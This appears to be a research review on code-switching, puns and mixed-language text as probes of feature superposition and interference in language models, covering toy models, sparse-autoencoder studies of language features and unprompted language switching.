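# Code-switching, puns and polyglot text as tests of feature interference and safety in AI models

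## What are code-switching, puns and polyglot text, and which features do they combine?

Code-switching is alternating between languages within a conversation or a sentence, as bilingual people do in speech and on social media. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025), a large annotated collection of Hindi-English sentences, gives the example of a writer who starts in Hindi with "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" (tomorrow I have to go to the office). After "but", the writer continues in English and warns that traffic, spelled ट्राफिक, will be an issue.

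Other text combines languages or meanings within a single word. *Room* means part of a house in English and cream in Dutch. *A good pun is its own reword* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes the pun "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace", where *peace* sounds like the *piece* a reader expects to be missing from a puzzle. Anyone with a little Spanish, French and English can coin *maripapfly* from *mariposa*, *papillon* and *butterfly*. Polyglot text is the broad term for writing that combines several languages, whether a bilingual speaker or a program produced it.

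Code-switching, puns and polyglot text interest researchers who study the inside of neural networks. A large language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, represents properties of its input as features. It can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. This does little harm as long as the overlapping features rarely occur together, as seems true of "this text is French" and "this text is Korean". But a sentence that mixes French with Korean may make both features active, and each may then distort the readout of the other, which is called interference.

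Do mixed languages, puns and hybrid words reveal interference inside models? Do they weaken safety behaviour, meaning both a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests and the filters that operators place around it? If so, is the effect large and reliable enough for an attacker to get past the safeguards in practice? A yes to one question does not settle the others. A model can fail on mixed text without interference, because its training data contained little such text, because its software splits foreign words into awkward pieces, or because its safety training was mostly in English.

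### Switching between and within sentences

Linguists call a switch between sentences inter-sentential and a switch within a sentence intra-sentential. Some writers use "code-mixing" only for switches within a sentence. Others use it as a synonym for code-switching, as Sitaram, Chandu and colleagues (2019) do in *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing*.

In many mixed sentences, one language, called the matrix language, supplies the grammar, and the speaker inserts words from another. In "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai" the word order and the verb are Hindi, and only *office* is English. The grammar becomes English after "but", so the sentence as a whole has no single matrix language. Script doesn't reliably show which language a word comes from in this sentence. The English words *office* and *traffic* are written in Devanagari, the usual script of Hindi, while most of the Hindi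 words are written in Latin letters.

The idea of a matrix language dominates computational work, but linguists dispute it. Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Code-switching* that it applies clause by clause, so it does not cover a sentence like the English-Afrikaans "I love Horlicks maar hier's niks" ("but there's nothing there"), where each clause keeps its own grammar. They also cite evidence that different methods of finding the matrix language agree reliably only on sentences with simple insertions. However, three annotators working for Sheth and colleagues agreed almost perfectly on the matrix language of 25,772 Hindi-English sentences (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.976, where 1 is full agreement). They agreed less on the language of individual words (0.834). The annotators probably agreed on the matrix language more consistently than the methods did because naming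 the dominant language of a whole sentence is a coarser task than the linguists' theory requires. The matrix language seems safe enough as a working label, at least for Hindi and English.

Borrowing also makes code-switching harder to identify. A speaker needs only one Spanish word, *baile* (a dance party), to say "This is a good baile!", and speakers of many languages use words such as *marketing* without needing to be bilingual. Doğruöz and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which every word belongs to one language but the meaning comes from another. Turkish speakers in the Netherlands say that they "did" primary school, using the Turkish verb *yapmak* in a sense of the Dutch *doen*. A program that labels words by language would not detect this mixing.

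Switching also follows patterns. For instance, it tends to happen where the word orders of the two languages coincide. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025) describes a chatbot that worked through a map task with people in mixed Spanish and English. When the bot switched at random, or produced unattested phrases such as "la fork", participants enjoyed the task less and completed it less successfully. A test that swaps random words of an English prompt into other languages therefore doesn't measure how a model handles ordinary bilingual writing.

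### Homographs, puns and hybrid words

*Room* is an interlingual homograph, a word with the same spelling but unrelated meanings in two languages, in this case Dutch and English. *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours* (van Geffen, 2020) contrasts it with cognates such as *tunnel*, which has the same form and meaning in both languages. People process cognates faster and with fewer errors than comparable words that belong to one language, whereas the two readings of a homograph may compete. The paper works with Multilink, a computer model of how bilinguals retrieve words. Given *room*, Multilink activates the English and Dutch words, then both concepts, and then the Dutch and English pronunciations for each concept. These four pronunciations compete, and the original model had no rule for choosing the correct translation.

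A pun depends on a similar collision, but the author intends both readings. Xu and colleagues break a pun into a pun word, an alternative word, a sense for each, and context words that support the two senses. In a homographic pun, the pun word and the alternative word are spelled the same. "Pick your friends, but not to pieces" uses *pick* for choosing and for finding fault. In a heterographic pun, the two words sound alike but are spelled differently, and only one of them appears. To recognize a pun that uses *peace* to suggest *piece*, a model that receives only text must have learned from other text that the two sound alike. Puns can also cross languages. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a study of 1,191 Indian billboards for the Amul brand, on which advertisers mixed Hindi and English partly to make puns.

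Hybrid words can come from regular bilingual grammar or from invention. German-Turkish bilinguals produce words such as *Aufgabeler*, "assignments", which *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) analyses as the German *Aufgabe* with the Turkish plural ending *-ler*. Other German-Turkish bilinguals will understand it because it follows regular grammar. A macaronic word like *maripapfly* is an invention that joins pieces of words from several languages, and no community uses it.

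### Tokens, features and sparse autoencoders

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. If the tokenizer keeps *room* whole, the model receives the same number for it in a Dutch recipe and an English hotel review. The tokenizer might split *Aufgabeler* into *Aufgabe* and *ler*, or into fragments that match neither language.

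Languages that share a tokenizer always share some tokens, and on balance this helps. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small models, each on English and one of six other languages, and varied which tokens the two languages shared. They then trained the models on an English reasoning task and tested them in the other language. With no shared tokens, the English-Spanish model got 43% of the Spanish items right, where guessing gives 33%. When the languages shared only the tokens with the least similar meanings, it got 75%. Similarity of meaning mattered more for distant languages. In Arabic, the score was 49% when the shared tokens were the least similar in meaning and 61% when they were the most similar. Tokens that serve two languages are therefore ordinary for a model, and researchers have to look for any harm from a word like *room* in particular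 cases.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its activation vector, which every layer updates using information from earlier tokens. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in these numbers, such as being in French or being about cooking. Researchers usually picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, often thousands. A feature direction is a fixed arrow in that space. To measure how strongly the feature is present, researchers multiply each number in the activation vector x by the corresponding number in the direction v and add up the results. A large sum means that x extends far in the direction of v.

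In Multilink the experimenter decides what each node stands for. Nobody does this for a trained language model, so researchers have to discover its features, and a common tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions v₁, v₂, … and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

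Here b is a constant offset, and each f is the strength of one dictionary entry. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing x closely and penalises it for using many entries at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is active and name it. An entry that is active on French text and almost inactive on other text is a language feature for French.

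The feature names are human guesses, and the sum never matches x exactly. An SAE trained mostly on single-language text may also describe mixed text badly, so a strange reading could come from the SAE rather than the model.

### Degrees of exclusivity

Two features are mutually exclusive if at most one of them is normally active at a time. In text, whether two features meet this definition depends on whether "at a time" means in the same document, sentence, word or token. The model has a separate activation vector for each token, and two features interfere directly only when both are active in the same vector.

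A code-switched sentence mixes two languages, but they don't necessarily overlap at any one word. In the Hindi-English example, "issue" is an English word in an English clause. Its vector may still carry the information that the sentence began in Hindi, since the model passes information forward from earlier tokens, but this would need to be measured. An inserted word comes closer to a real overlap. "Office" in the Hindi clause is an English word in a Hindi grammatical slot, and it would be useful for a model to represent both facts at the same position.

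With a homograph, the conflict is in one token and is usually brief. "Room" after "whipped" in a Dutch recipe can only mean cream, and the reader loses nothing by dropping the English meaning. With a pun, the reader has to keep both meanings to get the joke. But the features an English pun combines are meanings, which are less exclusive than languages. An article about a peace treaty may well mention pieces of land, so "peace" and "piece" exclude each other only as readings of the same word.

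Hybrid words combine parts from different languages, and the way the tokenizer splits them affects whether each token belongs to one language. If it separates *Aufgabe* from *ler*, each token has one language and the word resembles a very short code-switched sentence. If it splits the word elsewhere, some token may belong to neither language. Hybrid words also complicate language identification, the task of labelling text by language. *Subword-Level Language Identification for Intra-Word Code-Switching* (Mager, Çetinoğlu and Kann, 2019) explains that systems for mixed text traditionally assumed one language per word, which doesn't hold for these words. Even some ordinary words may have no single correct label. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) lists names, numbers and vocabulary that related languages share.

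### How common is mixed text?

More than half of the world's people speak at least two languages. In *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025) cite figures from two language-learning companies that 43% are bilingual and a further 13% trilingual. How often these people switch languages depends heavily on the setting. Sitaram and colleagues cite an estimate that around 3.5% of tweets were code-switched. In *CS-YODAS*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched YouTube transcripts and found switching within 6.87% of Hindi segments, 1.64% of Arabic ones and 0.01% of Russian ones. They treat these rates as lower bounds. In a human-checked sample, about 30% of the segments their method accepted were false alarms, but the method also missed 87 of 171 genuine cases, including 28 of the 30 Russian ones. Switching was more common in videos about games and computers than in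 those about law, health or science.

Topic seems to matter in conversations with chatbots too. Twenty participants in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) switched language an average of 0.05 times each when discussing university matters with a GPT model, and 0.70 times when discussing culture. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

Training data contains some of this text. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined a web corpus of 240 billion tokens in English, German, Spanish and French. About 2% of the corpus was bilingual, and 72% of that bilingual part was code-switching, or roughly 1.4% of the whole. The paper defines code-switching broadly, including any article with an embedded foreign quotation, and most tokens in such an article may be in long stretches of one language.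 Even so, "French" and "English" are only partly exclusive features, and a model trained on billions of tokens has had many chances to learn what to do when both apply.

Shao and colleagues also trained models on a version of the corpus without any bilingual documents, so two languages almost never appeared in the same document. These models scored 56% lower on translation than models trained with bilingual documents, but only about 10% lower when a passage was in one language and the question about it in another. The test did not include switches inside a sentence.

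Evaluation has lagged behind use. Sheth and colleagues surveyed 327 studies and found more than 30 datasets covering more than 80 languages. They judge that benchmarks, the standard test sets for models, still under-represent spontaneous switching, and that existing ones suit classification and retrieval better than complex reasoning or long-form writing. They also list safety among the neglected areas. English is one of the languages in 72% of the speech datasets and 92% of the social media datasets, so a pair such as French and Korean has hardly any tests of its own. To fill the gaps, researchers increasingly generate mixed text with language models, but human judges found only 60–65% of it acceptable. Mixtures of three languages are even rarer in the datasets, although 7% of India's population is trilingual.

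## What should happen when features that normally exclude each other are active together?

When features that normally exclude each other are active together, how much harm superposition does depends on how their directions overlap. Researchers have worked this out in very small networks, where they choose the features and can check every number.

### A small model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of feature values through a narrow layer and then restore the list:

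h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x holds the value of each feature, between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments, most values are zero on any one input. Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The vector h, which stands in for a language model's activation vector, is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read the features back, the network multiplies h by Wᵀ, which compares h with each direction in turn. It then adds a constant bias b and applies the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is x′, and training adjusts W and b to bring it as close to x as possible.

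Suppose that every direction v has length 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), where the sum runs over every other feature i,

as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) write it in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is the interference, which adds up the activations of all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. The overlap is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

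If only one feature is active, a negative overlap does no harm, because it pushes the readouts of the inactive features below zero and the ReLU sets them back to zero. A positive overlap produces small false readings, which the network can remove only with a negative bias. Storing two features in opposite directions therefore causes little interference if they rarely occur together.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the expected error when a network with a single dimension has to represent two features. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores one feature and ignores the other, its expected squared error is p. If it stores the two in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are on, and the expected squared error is 2p². With p at 1%, the expected errors are 0.01 and 0.0002 respectively.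 If the features never occur together, storing them in opposite directions causes no error.

### Where training places the features

These arrangements emerge during training without being specified. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

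In those runs the features were independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on four features that came in two pairs, again with two dimensions. Training placed the features in a pair at right angles if they were always active together, so that they did not interfere, and in opposite directions if they were never active together. Three correlated pairs could not fit at right angles in two dimensions, and the two features in each pair ended up side by side, with positive overlap. As the features became active more often, those in a pair began to merge into one direction, and the network could no longer distinguish them.

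These results suggest that if French and Korean almost never occur together in a model's training text, the directions of their features will have a negative overlap. But going from six features to a language model is a large extrapolation, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

A direction has only one exact opposite, so a model with many languages cannot place them all opposite each other. Three directions in a plane can be 120° apart, which gives each pair an overlap of −0.5. N directions can spread out evenly in N − 1 dimensions, with an overlap of −1/(N − 1) between each pair. For a hundred languages in 99 dimensions, that overlap would be about −0.01, and mixing two of them at equal strength would lower each readout by 1%. Mutual exclusivity therefore causes serious interference only if the model stores its language features in far fewer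 dimensions than it has languages, or places a particular pair close to opposite.

### An antipodal pair and a pentagon

The simplest bad case is one antipodal pair of features in one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The activation h is the first feature's value minus the second's. If both are active at 1, h is 0 and both outputs are 0, as they would be for an empty input. If the first is active at 1 and the second at 0.4, h is 0.6. The first output is then 0.6, and the ReLU turns the second from −0.6 into 0. The output would be the same if the first feature were active at 0.6 and the second were absent.

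Less extreme overlaps do less damage. If the overlap is −0.5, activations of 1 and 0.4 give readouts of 0.8 and 0, so the weaker feature still disappears. If the overlap is −0.1, the same activations give readouts of 0.96 and 0.30, so both features remain. For an overlap of −c, the weaker feature disappears when its activation is at most c times the stronger one's.

The pentagon can also produce a false reading. Suppose its five directions are numbered from 1 to 5 around the circle. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. With zero bias and activations of 1, the readouts after the ReLU are as follows.

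| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature 2 reads 0.62. The directions of 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along direction 2, so h is the same vector that feature 2 would produce on its own at 0.62. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are active together, both read too high, but neither is lost and no third feature appears.

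Elhage and colleagues found that trained pentagons have a slight negative bias, which trims the false readings of 0.31, and slightly longer directions to compensate. This improves the readings for single features but worsens them for mixtures. If the bias is just strong enough to remove those false readings, and the directions are long enough for a lone feature at 1 to still read 1, the bias must be −0.45. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both then read 0, and the inactive feature 2 reads 0.45.

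### Groups of features that exclude each other

Superposition is usually thought to work because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) argues that mutual exclusiveness may be more fundamental. Unlike sparsity, which treats all features alike, exclusiveness depends on which features occur together. A network can safely overlap the features within an exclusive group, as long as it keeps different groups at right angles.

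To test this, Huang and Hahn trained a 12-dimensional version of the toy model on 40 features, split into two groups of 20. Each group had no active feature on 25% of inputs and exactly one on the rest, with a random value between 0 and 1. The trained network placed every feature of one group at right angles to every feature of the other, while features within a group overlapped and together took up five dimensions. The reconstruction missed only 5.9% of the variation in the feature values.

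On 56% of these inputs, two features were active together, one from each group, and the network performed well. Language and topic may work the same way. "This text is French" often occurs with "this text is about cooking", so it is useful for a model to keep the two features from interfering with each other. "French" and "Korean" would belong to the same group.

The data for the 40-feature run ruled out two features from the same group being active together. Huang and Hahn illustrate that case in a separate model with five features in two dimensions, where two active features partly cancelled and the restored list did not match the original.

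Geometry gives a rough estimate of the interference in the larger run. Shi and colleagues state a lower bound on the total overlap of any set of directions of length 1. For 20 directions in five dimensions, it implies a typical overlap of at least 0.4, with some overlaps positive and some negative. A second active feature from the same group would then typically shift the first feature's readout by about 0.4 times the second feature's activation. This would distort the readout badly, but cancelling it completely would take a pair with an unusually strong negative overlap.

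Huang and Hahn's results also suggest that sparsity and exclusiveness are compatible explanations for overlap. When they made each group inactive 75% of the time instead of 25%, features from different groups began to overlap slightly, because the two groups were active together less often. In both accounts, overlap does little harm when features are rarely active together. Exclusiveness is the extreme case, and it can hold even when both features are very common. For example, a feature for English or French may be active on a large share of a model's training text and still seldom occur with a feature for Korean.

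Huang and Hahn think that groups of mutually exclusive features are pervasive in language. A token that follows "the" cannot also follow another word, and a sentence whose subject is Alice does not have Bob as its subject. The second example has exceptions, such as "Alice and Bob left", so features in real groups probably do occur together sometimes.

They also looked for groups in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by dividing its activation space into parts that are as independent as possible. They then replaced one part at a time with its value from a different sentence, to measure how much one kind of information, such as the identity of the previous token, was concentrated in a few parts. On a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to nearly 1 (all in one part), their method scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.21 for a random division. This supports the idea that a real model keeps different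 kinds of information in different subspaces. The experiment doesn't show how the values overlap within a subspace, which is what matters for a mixture of two languages.

### Could a better decoder recover both features?

In the worked examples, two features are active out of a total of two or five. A language model may have many thousands of features, and a mixed sentence perhaps adds one language feature to dozens that are already active. The input is still sparse. Mathematicians have long known that sparse lists can be recovered after heavy compression, which is studied in the field of compressed sensing.

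*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) applies the classical result of compressed sensing to language models. If at most k of n features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover all of them exactly, as long as the directions are suitable and the decoder is nonlinear. The decoder searches the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h and picks the one with the smallest total. If 50 features out of a million are active, adding a 51st raises the required number of dimensions by only about 2%, so on this view a second language should cause little disturbance.

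The reply is a good one for directions scattered roughly at random through a large space. However, the theorem shows only that suitable directions exist, not that training produces them. If training has placed two exclusive features in opposite directions, activations of 1 and 1 give the same h as no activation, and no decoder can tell these inputs apart. In the pentagon, the compressed-sensing decoder would wrongly interpret the mixture of features 1 and 3 as feature 2 at 0.62, because it prefers the smaller total activation, and the true total is 2. Shi and colleagues give a similar case with three directions 120° apart, where all three features active at equal strength look the same as none.

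A model probably does not decode its activations this well either. A single layer mostly reads features with fixed directions, as the toy model does. Garg and colleagues prove that reading every combination accurately with fixed directions requires a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of k, and that adding a bias and an activation function such as the ReLU does not help much. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) likewise notes that linear decoding may disturb the readouts of both active and inactive features, while nonlinear methods recover features more cleanly. A model with many layers could in principle do something closer to the full search, but these theorems do not establish that any model does.

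Garg and colleagues show that a model can also limit interference by reading a feature along a different direction from the one it uses to store it. In their example, the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the model reads each feature along a direction at right angles to the other's stored direction, so neither disturbs the other. Finding that two stored directions overlap therefore doesn't show that the features interfere. This method fails for exact opposites, because any direction that responds to one also responds to the other with equal strength and opposite sign. It is also insufficient when the features far outnumber the dimensions.

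Researchers' tools have the same limits. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that a standard sparse autoencoder reads features with one linear step and a ReLU, so it falls short of the best possible recovery. Autoencoders with more complex encoders do better. The paper leaves open how such methods perform on inputs unlike their training data, as mixed text often is.

The compressed-sensing reply is therefore strong if the directions of a model's language features are close to random, but weak if training has used the features' mutual exclusivity to place them opposite each other or crowd them into a small subspace.

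### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can also be useful when features often occur together. They trained the toy model on Wikipedia text. Each feature recorded whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features were correlated as words are in ordinary writing.

In the trained network, "December" overlapped positively with "Christmas", so when both words occurred in a passage, interference from "December" correctly strengthened the readout of "Christmas". For example, two features can have directions 60° apart, each with a squared length of 2/3. If both are active at 1, each feature's readout gets 2/3 from its own activation and 1/3 from the other's, for a total of exactly 1. If only one is active, its readout is 2/3 instead of 1, and the inactive feature's readout is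 1/3 instead of 0. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 would give correct readouts in both cases.

Prieto and colleagues found this pattern for words related to the Beatles. In ordinary passages, the network restored "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with scores above 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When a word was the only active feature, its score was close to zero. For 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network restored the word better in context than alone. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false readings in passages that only resembled those about the Beatles.

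This arrangement was more common when the narrow layer had very few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, a network with fewer than six dimensions placed them in a circle, with related features next to each other. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in antipodal pairs instead. The same data can therefore lead to helpful or harmful overlaps, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

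If a model has seen many sentences that mix, say, Hindi and English, training should have favored placing the two languages' features at right angles or letting them support each other. But the benefit depends on new text having the same correlations as the training text. Prieto and colleagues note that when the correlations differ, the interference lines up less well with the signal. A model that has learned to handle Hindi mixed with English may therefore have learned nothing about handling Hindi mixed with Korean.

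### Predictions for mixed text

The toy models lead to several testable predictions for language models, which apply only where a single token's activation vector carries both language features. Stevinson and colleagues consider inputs that an attacker designs to combine features in ways natural text never does. People write mixed-language text all the time, so its effects may well be milder.

When a Korean word appears in a French sentence, one language's feature will often be more active than the other's. If the two features' directions have a strongly negative overlap, the weaker feature should read zero, and the stronger should read lower than it does in single-language text. The point at which the weaker feature disappears should depend on the overlap, as in the calculation with −c above.

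**Both features can be lost** if their directions are nearly opposite and the two languages are about equally active, since both should then read close to zero. A researcher could test for this by gradually raising the share of Korean in a French passage. If the directions are opposite, the French readout should fall to zero before the Korean one begins to rise, whereas if they are at right angles, both should be clearly readable when the passage mixes the two languages about equally.

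**The model may wrongly read a third feature as active** when the directions of two active features add up to something close to the third, as in the pentagon. The third feature might be another language or a property unrelated to language. This is probably the most informative prediction, because a researcher can make it in advance. They can find the directions for French and Korean from single-language text, see which other feature the sum points towards, and predict that this feature will become active on mixed text. Scarce training data or awkward tokenisation could also make a model misread mixed text, but neither would explain why the errors follow this sum. An SAE can produce the same false reading through its own poor decoding, so the test also needs to check the model's behaviour. For example, if the model itself is misreading the text, removing the third feature from the activations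 should correct its output.

Results on correlated features suggest that languages often mixed in training may interfere with each other less, but neither Elhage and colleagues nor Prieto and colleagues tested this on pairs of languages. If so, Hindi and English should interfere less than Hindi and Korean, and their directions should have an overlap that is closer to zero or positive. Better performance on Hindi and English would not be enough to confirm this. Languages that people often mix online also tend to have more training text of every kind, so a shortage of data for the other pair would produce the same ranking. A fair test would compare pairs in which the model knows the individual languages equally well, and would measure the overlaps as well as the errors.

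## Are two languages mutually exclusive inside a language model?

Two language features can interfere directly only if both are active on the same token, and experiments with SAEs suggest that mixed text can make this happen. When a sentence in one language contains a word from another, both languages' features tend to be partly active on that word, and the surrounding sentence weakens the feature for the word's own language. It is much less clear whether the two features also have opposing directions, as the toy models predict for mutually exclusive features.

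### Finding a language's features

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language features in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 100 sentences through each model in ten languages. The sentences were translations of each other, so the main difference between versions was the language. For each SAE feature and each language L, they calculated a score:

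score = (mean activation on L) − (average of the mean activations on the other nine languages)

The highest-scoring features count as the features of L. In most languages one feature scored far above the rest, though some had a strong second feature. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, feature 13788 was highly active on Chinese and barely active on the other languages. The researchers left English out of most of the analysis because it is the main training language and often behaves differently.

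A feature with a high score for one language may also respond to another. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 60 on both French and Spanish, and 0 on the other eight languages. Its score for each of the two is 60 − 60/9, or about 53, so it would rank high on both lists. This happens in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features in six layers.

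Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used a different rule, SAE-LAPE, based on how often a feature is active rather than how strongly. They kept a feature if it was active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and if it was active less than half as often in each of 14 other languages. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 passed. The rule would still accept a French feature that is active on 60% of French tokens and 25% of Spanish ones. One Turkish feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

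The single-language features were mostly in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits a common view of multilingual models, in which early layers convert text into a form that many languages share and late layers convert it back into a particular language. If this view is right, two languages have more opportunity to conflict in the later layers.

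### Removing and adding a language

To test whether a model uses these features, Deng and colleagues removed the part of each activation vector that lies along a feature's direction. For a direction d of length 1, the new vector is

x′ = x − (d · x)d

They did this for a language's top two features, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Predictions got much worse for that language and changed far less for the others. Removing the French features also worsened predictions for Spanish in some layers, probably because the two languages share features, but had almost no effect on Japanese. In some layers, removing both French features worsened French predictions by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, probably because each feature can partly make up for the loss of the other.

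Andrylie and colleagues found much the same when they subtracted language features. When they added them, the pattern reversed. A language's features had little effect on text in that language but could badly disrupt predictions in others. Adding features could also change the language the model wrote in, although large additions made the text less coherent. A strong language feature doesn't force every token into that language. When the model wrote Python with its German features strengthened, it kept the commands in English and put German inside the quotation marks.

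Deng and colleagues also switched models from one language to another by adding the difference between the two languages' average activations. They added it only at tokens where the features of the original language were active. Depending on the model and language, 72–97% of the continuations were in the intended language.

### A foreign noun at the end of a sentence

Each text in those experiments was in a single language. To test mixed text, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write five simple sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. In one example, an English sentence about a woman enjoying a museum's gallery ends in the Spanish *galería*. The researchers measured the language features on the final noun, both by itself and preceded by the rest of the sentence.

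A French or Korean noun by itself activated the Spanish feature only weakly. After a Spanish opening, the same noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly, though still less than a Spanish noun in that position did, and activated its own language's feature less. Both changes were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and larger in deeper layers. The same patterns appeared with Japanese and Thai openings and in the two other models.

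The features of two languages can thus be active on one token, with the context strengthening one and weakening the other. Interference between overlapping directions could cause this, but so could a model correctly using context to work out which language it is reading. The difference between French and Korean fits the second explanation better, because a French noun in Latin letters could easily be a Spanish word, while a noun in Korean script is clearly Korean. If interference were the whole explanation, the noun's own feature should fall most where the two languages' directions are most opposed. French and Spanish are unlikely to be that pair, since they share features in some layers. The larger changes in deeper layers also fit the use of context, because information from earlier tokens has had more chances to reach the noun.

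The experiment uses only five sentences per language, and only the last noun is foreign, so it doesn't cover switches in the middle of a sentence or text that continues in the second language. The comparison with a noun by itself is also imperfect, because any opening, even one in the noun's own language, might change how active the features are. Models can have unusual activations at the start of a text. When Alibaba's Qwen Team trained the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), they had to filter out extremely large activations, many of them on the first token. Comparing a French noun after a Spanish opening with the same noun after a French opening would avoid this problem.

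### Models that switch language unprompted

Models sometimes insert a few words of another language into an answer for no apparent reason. In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which five models switched to Chinese when the answer should have contained none. The models switched more often when answering in Thai and Arabic than in the other languages. The researchers then tracked the Chinese feature over the tokens before each switch, using its pre-activation, which is its value before the SAE's ReLU and can be negative.

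On average, the Chinese feature's pre-activation rose before a model switched to Chinese, and was higher at the token just before the switch than at earlier ones. When the researchers subtracted the Chinese feature from the final layer at that token, the models switched less often, and larger subtractions reduced switching more. Subtracting the English feature made little difference.

The subtraction shows that the feature affects the output, but not why the feature rose. The final layer leads directly to the choice of the next token, so removing a direction that favors Chinese tokens should reduce the amount of Chinese whatever the original cause. *Qwen-Scope* isn't independent confirmation, because it presents the same analysis of the same five models and several of the same researchers worked on it. It adds an example in which a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese while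 a Chinese feature was highly active. Suppressing that feature produced an answer entirely in English.

Subtracting a feature every time a model runs is inconvenient, and large subtractions can harm the model's other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore developed SASFT, which adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers). To prevent switches to Chinese, for example, the penalty applies when a Chinese feature's pre-activation on text in another language exceeds its average for that language. The table shows the percentage of answers with an unwanted switch after ordinary fine-tuning and after SASFT, for the larger of two training sets.

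| Model | To Chinese | To Russian | To Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 3.45 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.46 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.07 |

Across both training sets, SASFT cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 cases. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by no more than two or three points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers in a single language was less reliable, and in one case more than doubled the rate of switching. Switching was rare even before this training, usually affecting less than 1% of answers, so two languages seldom compete strongly enough to change these models' output when the prompt gives no reason to switch.

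### When the output language becomes fixed

English may be an exception to the idea that languages exclude each other, because models seem to use it internally while writing in other languages. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens, which converts the activations of an intermediate layer into words as if that layer were the last. As four models wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, many of the nouns and verbs appeared in English first. For Mandarin, this happened with 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, built for 23 languages, and 71% in Gemma-2-27B, trained mainly in English. This suggests that even single-language text can involve two languages internally, though it doesn't prove that an English language feature was active.

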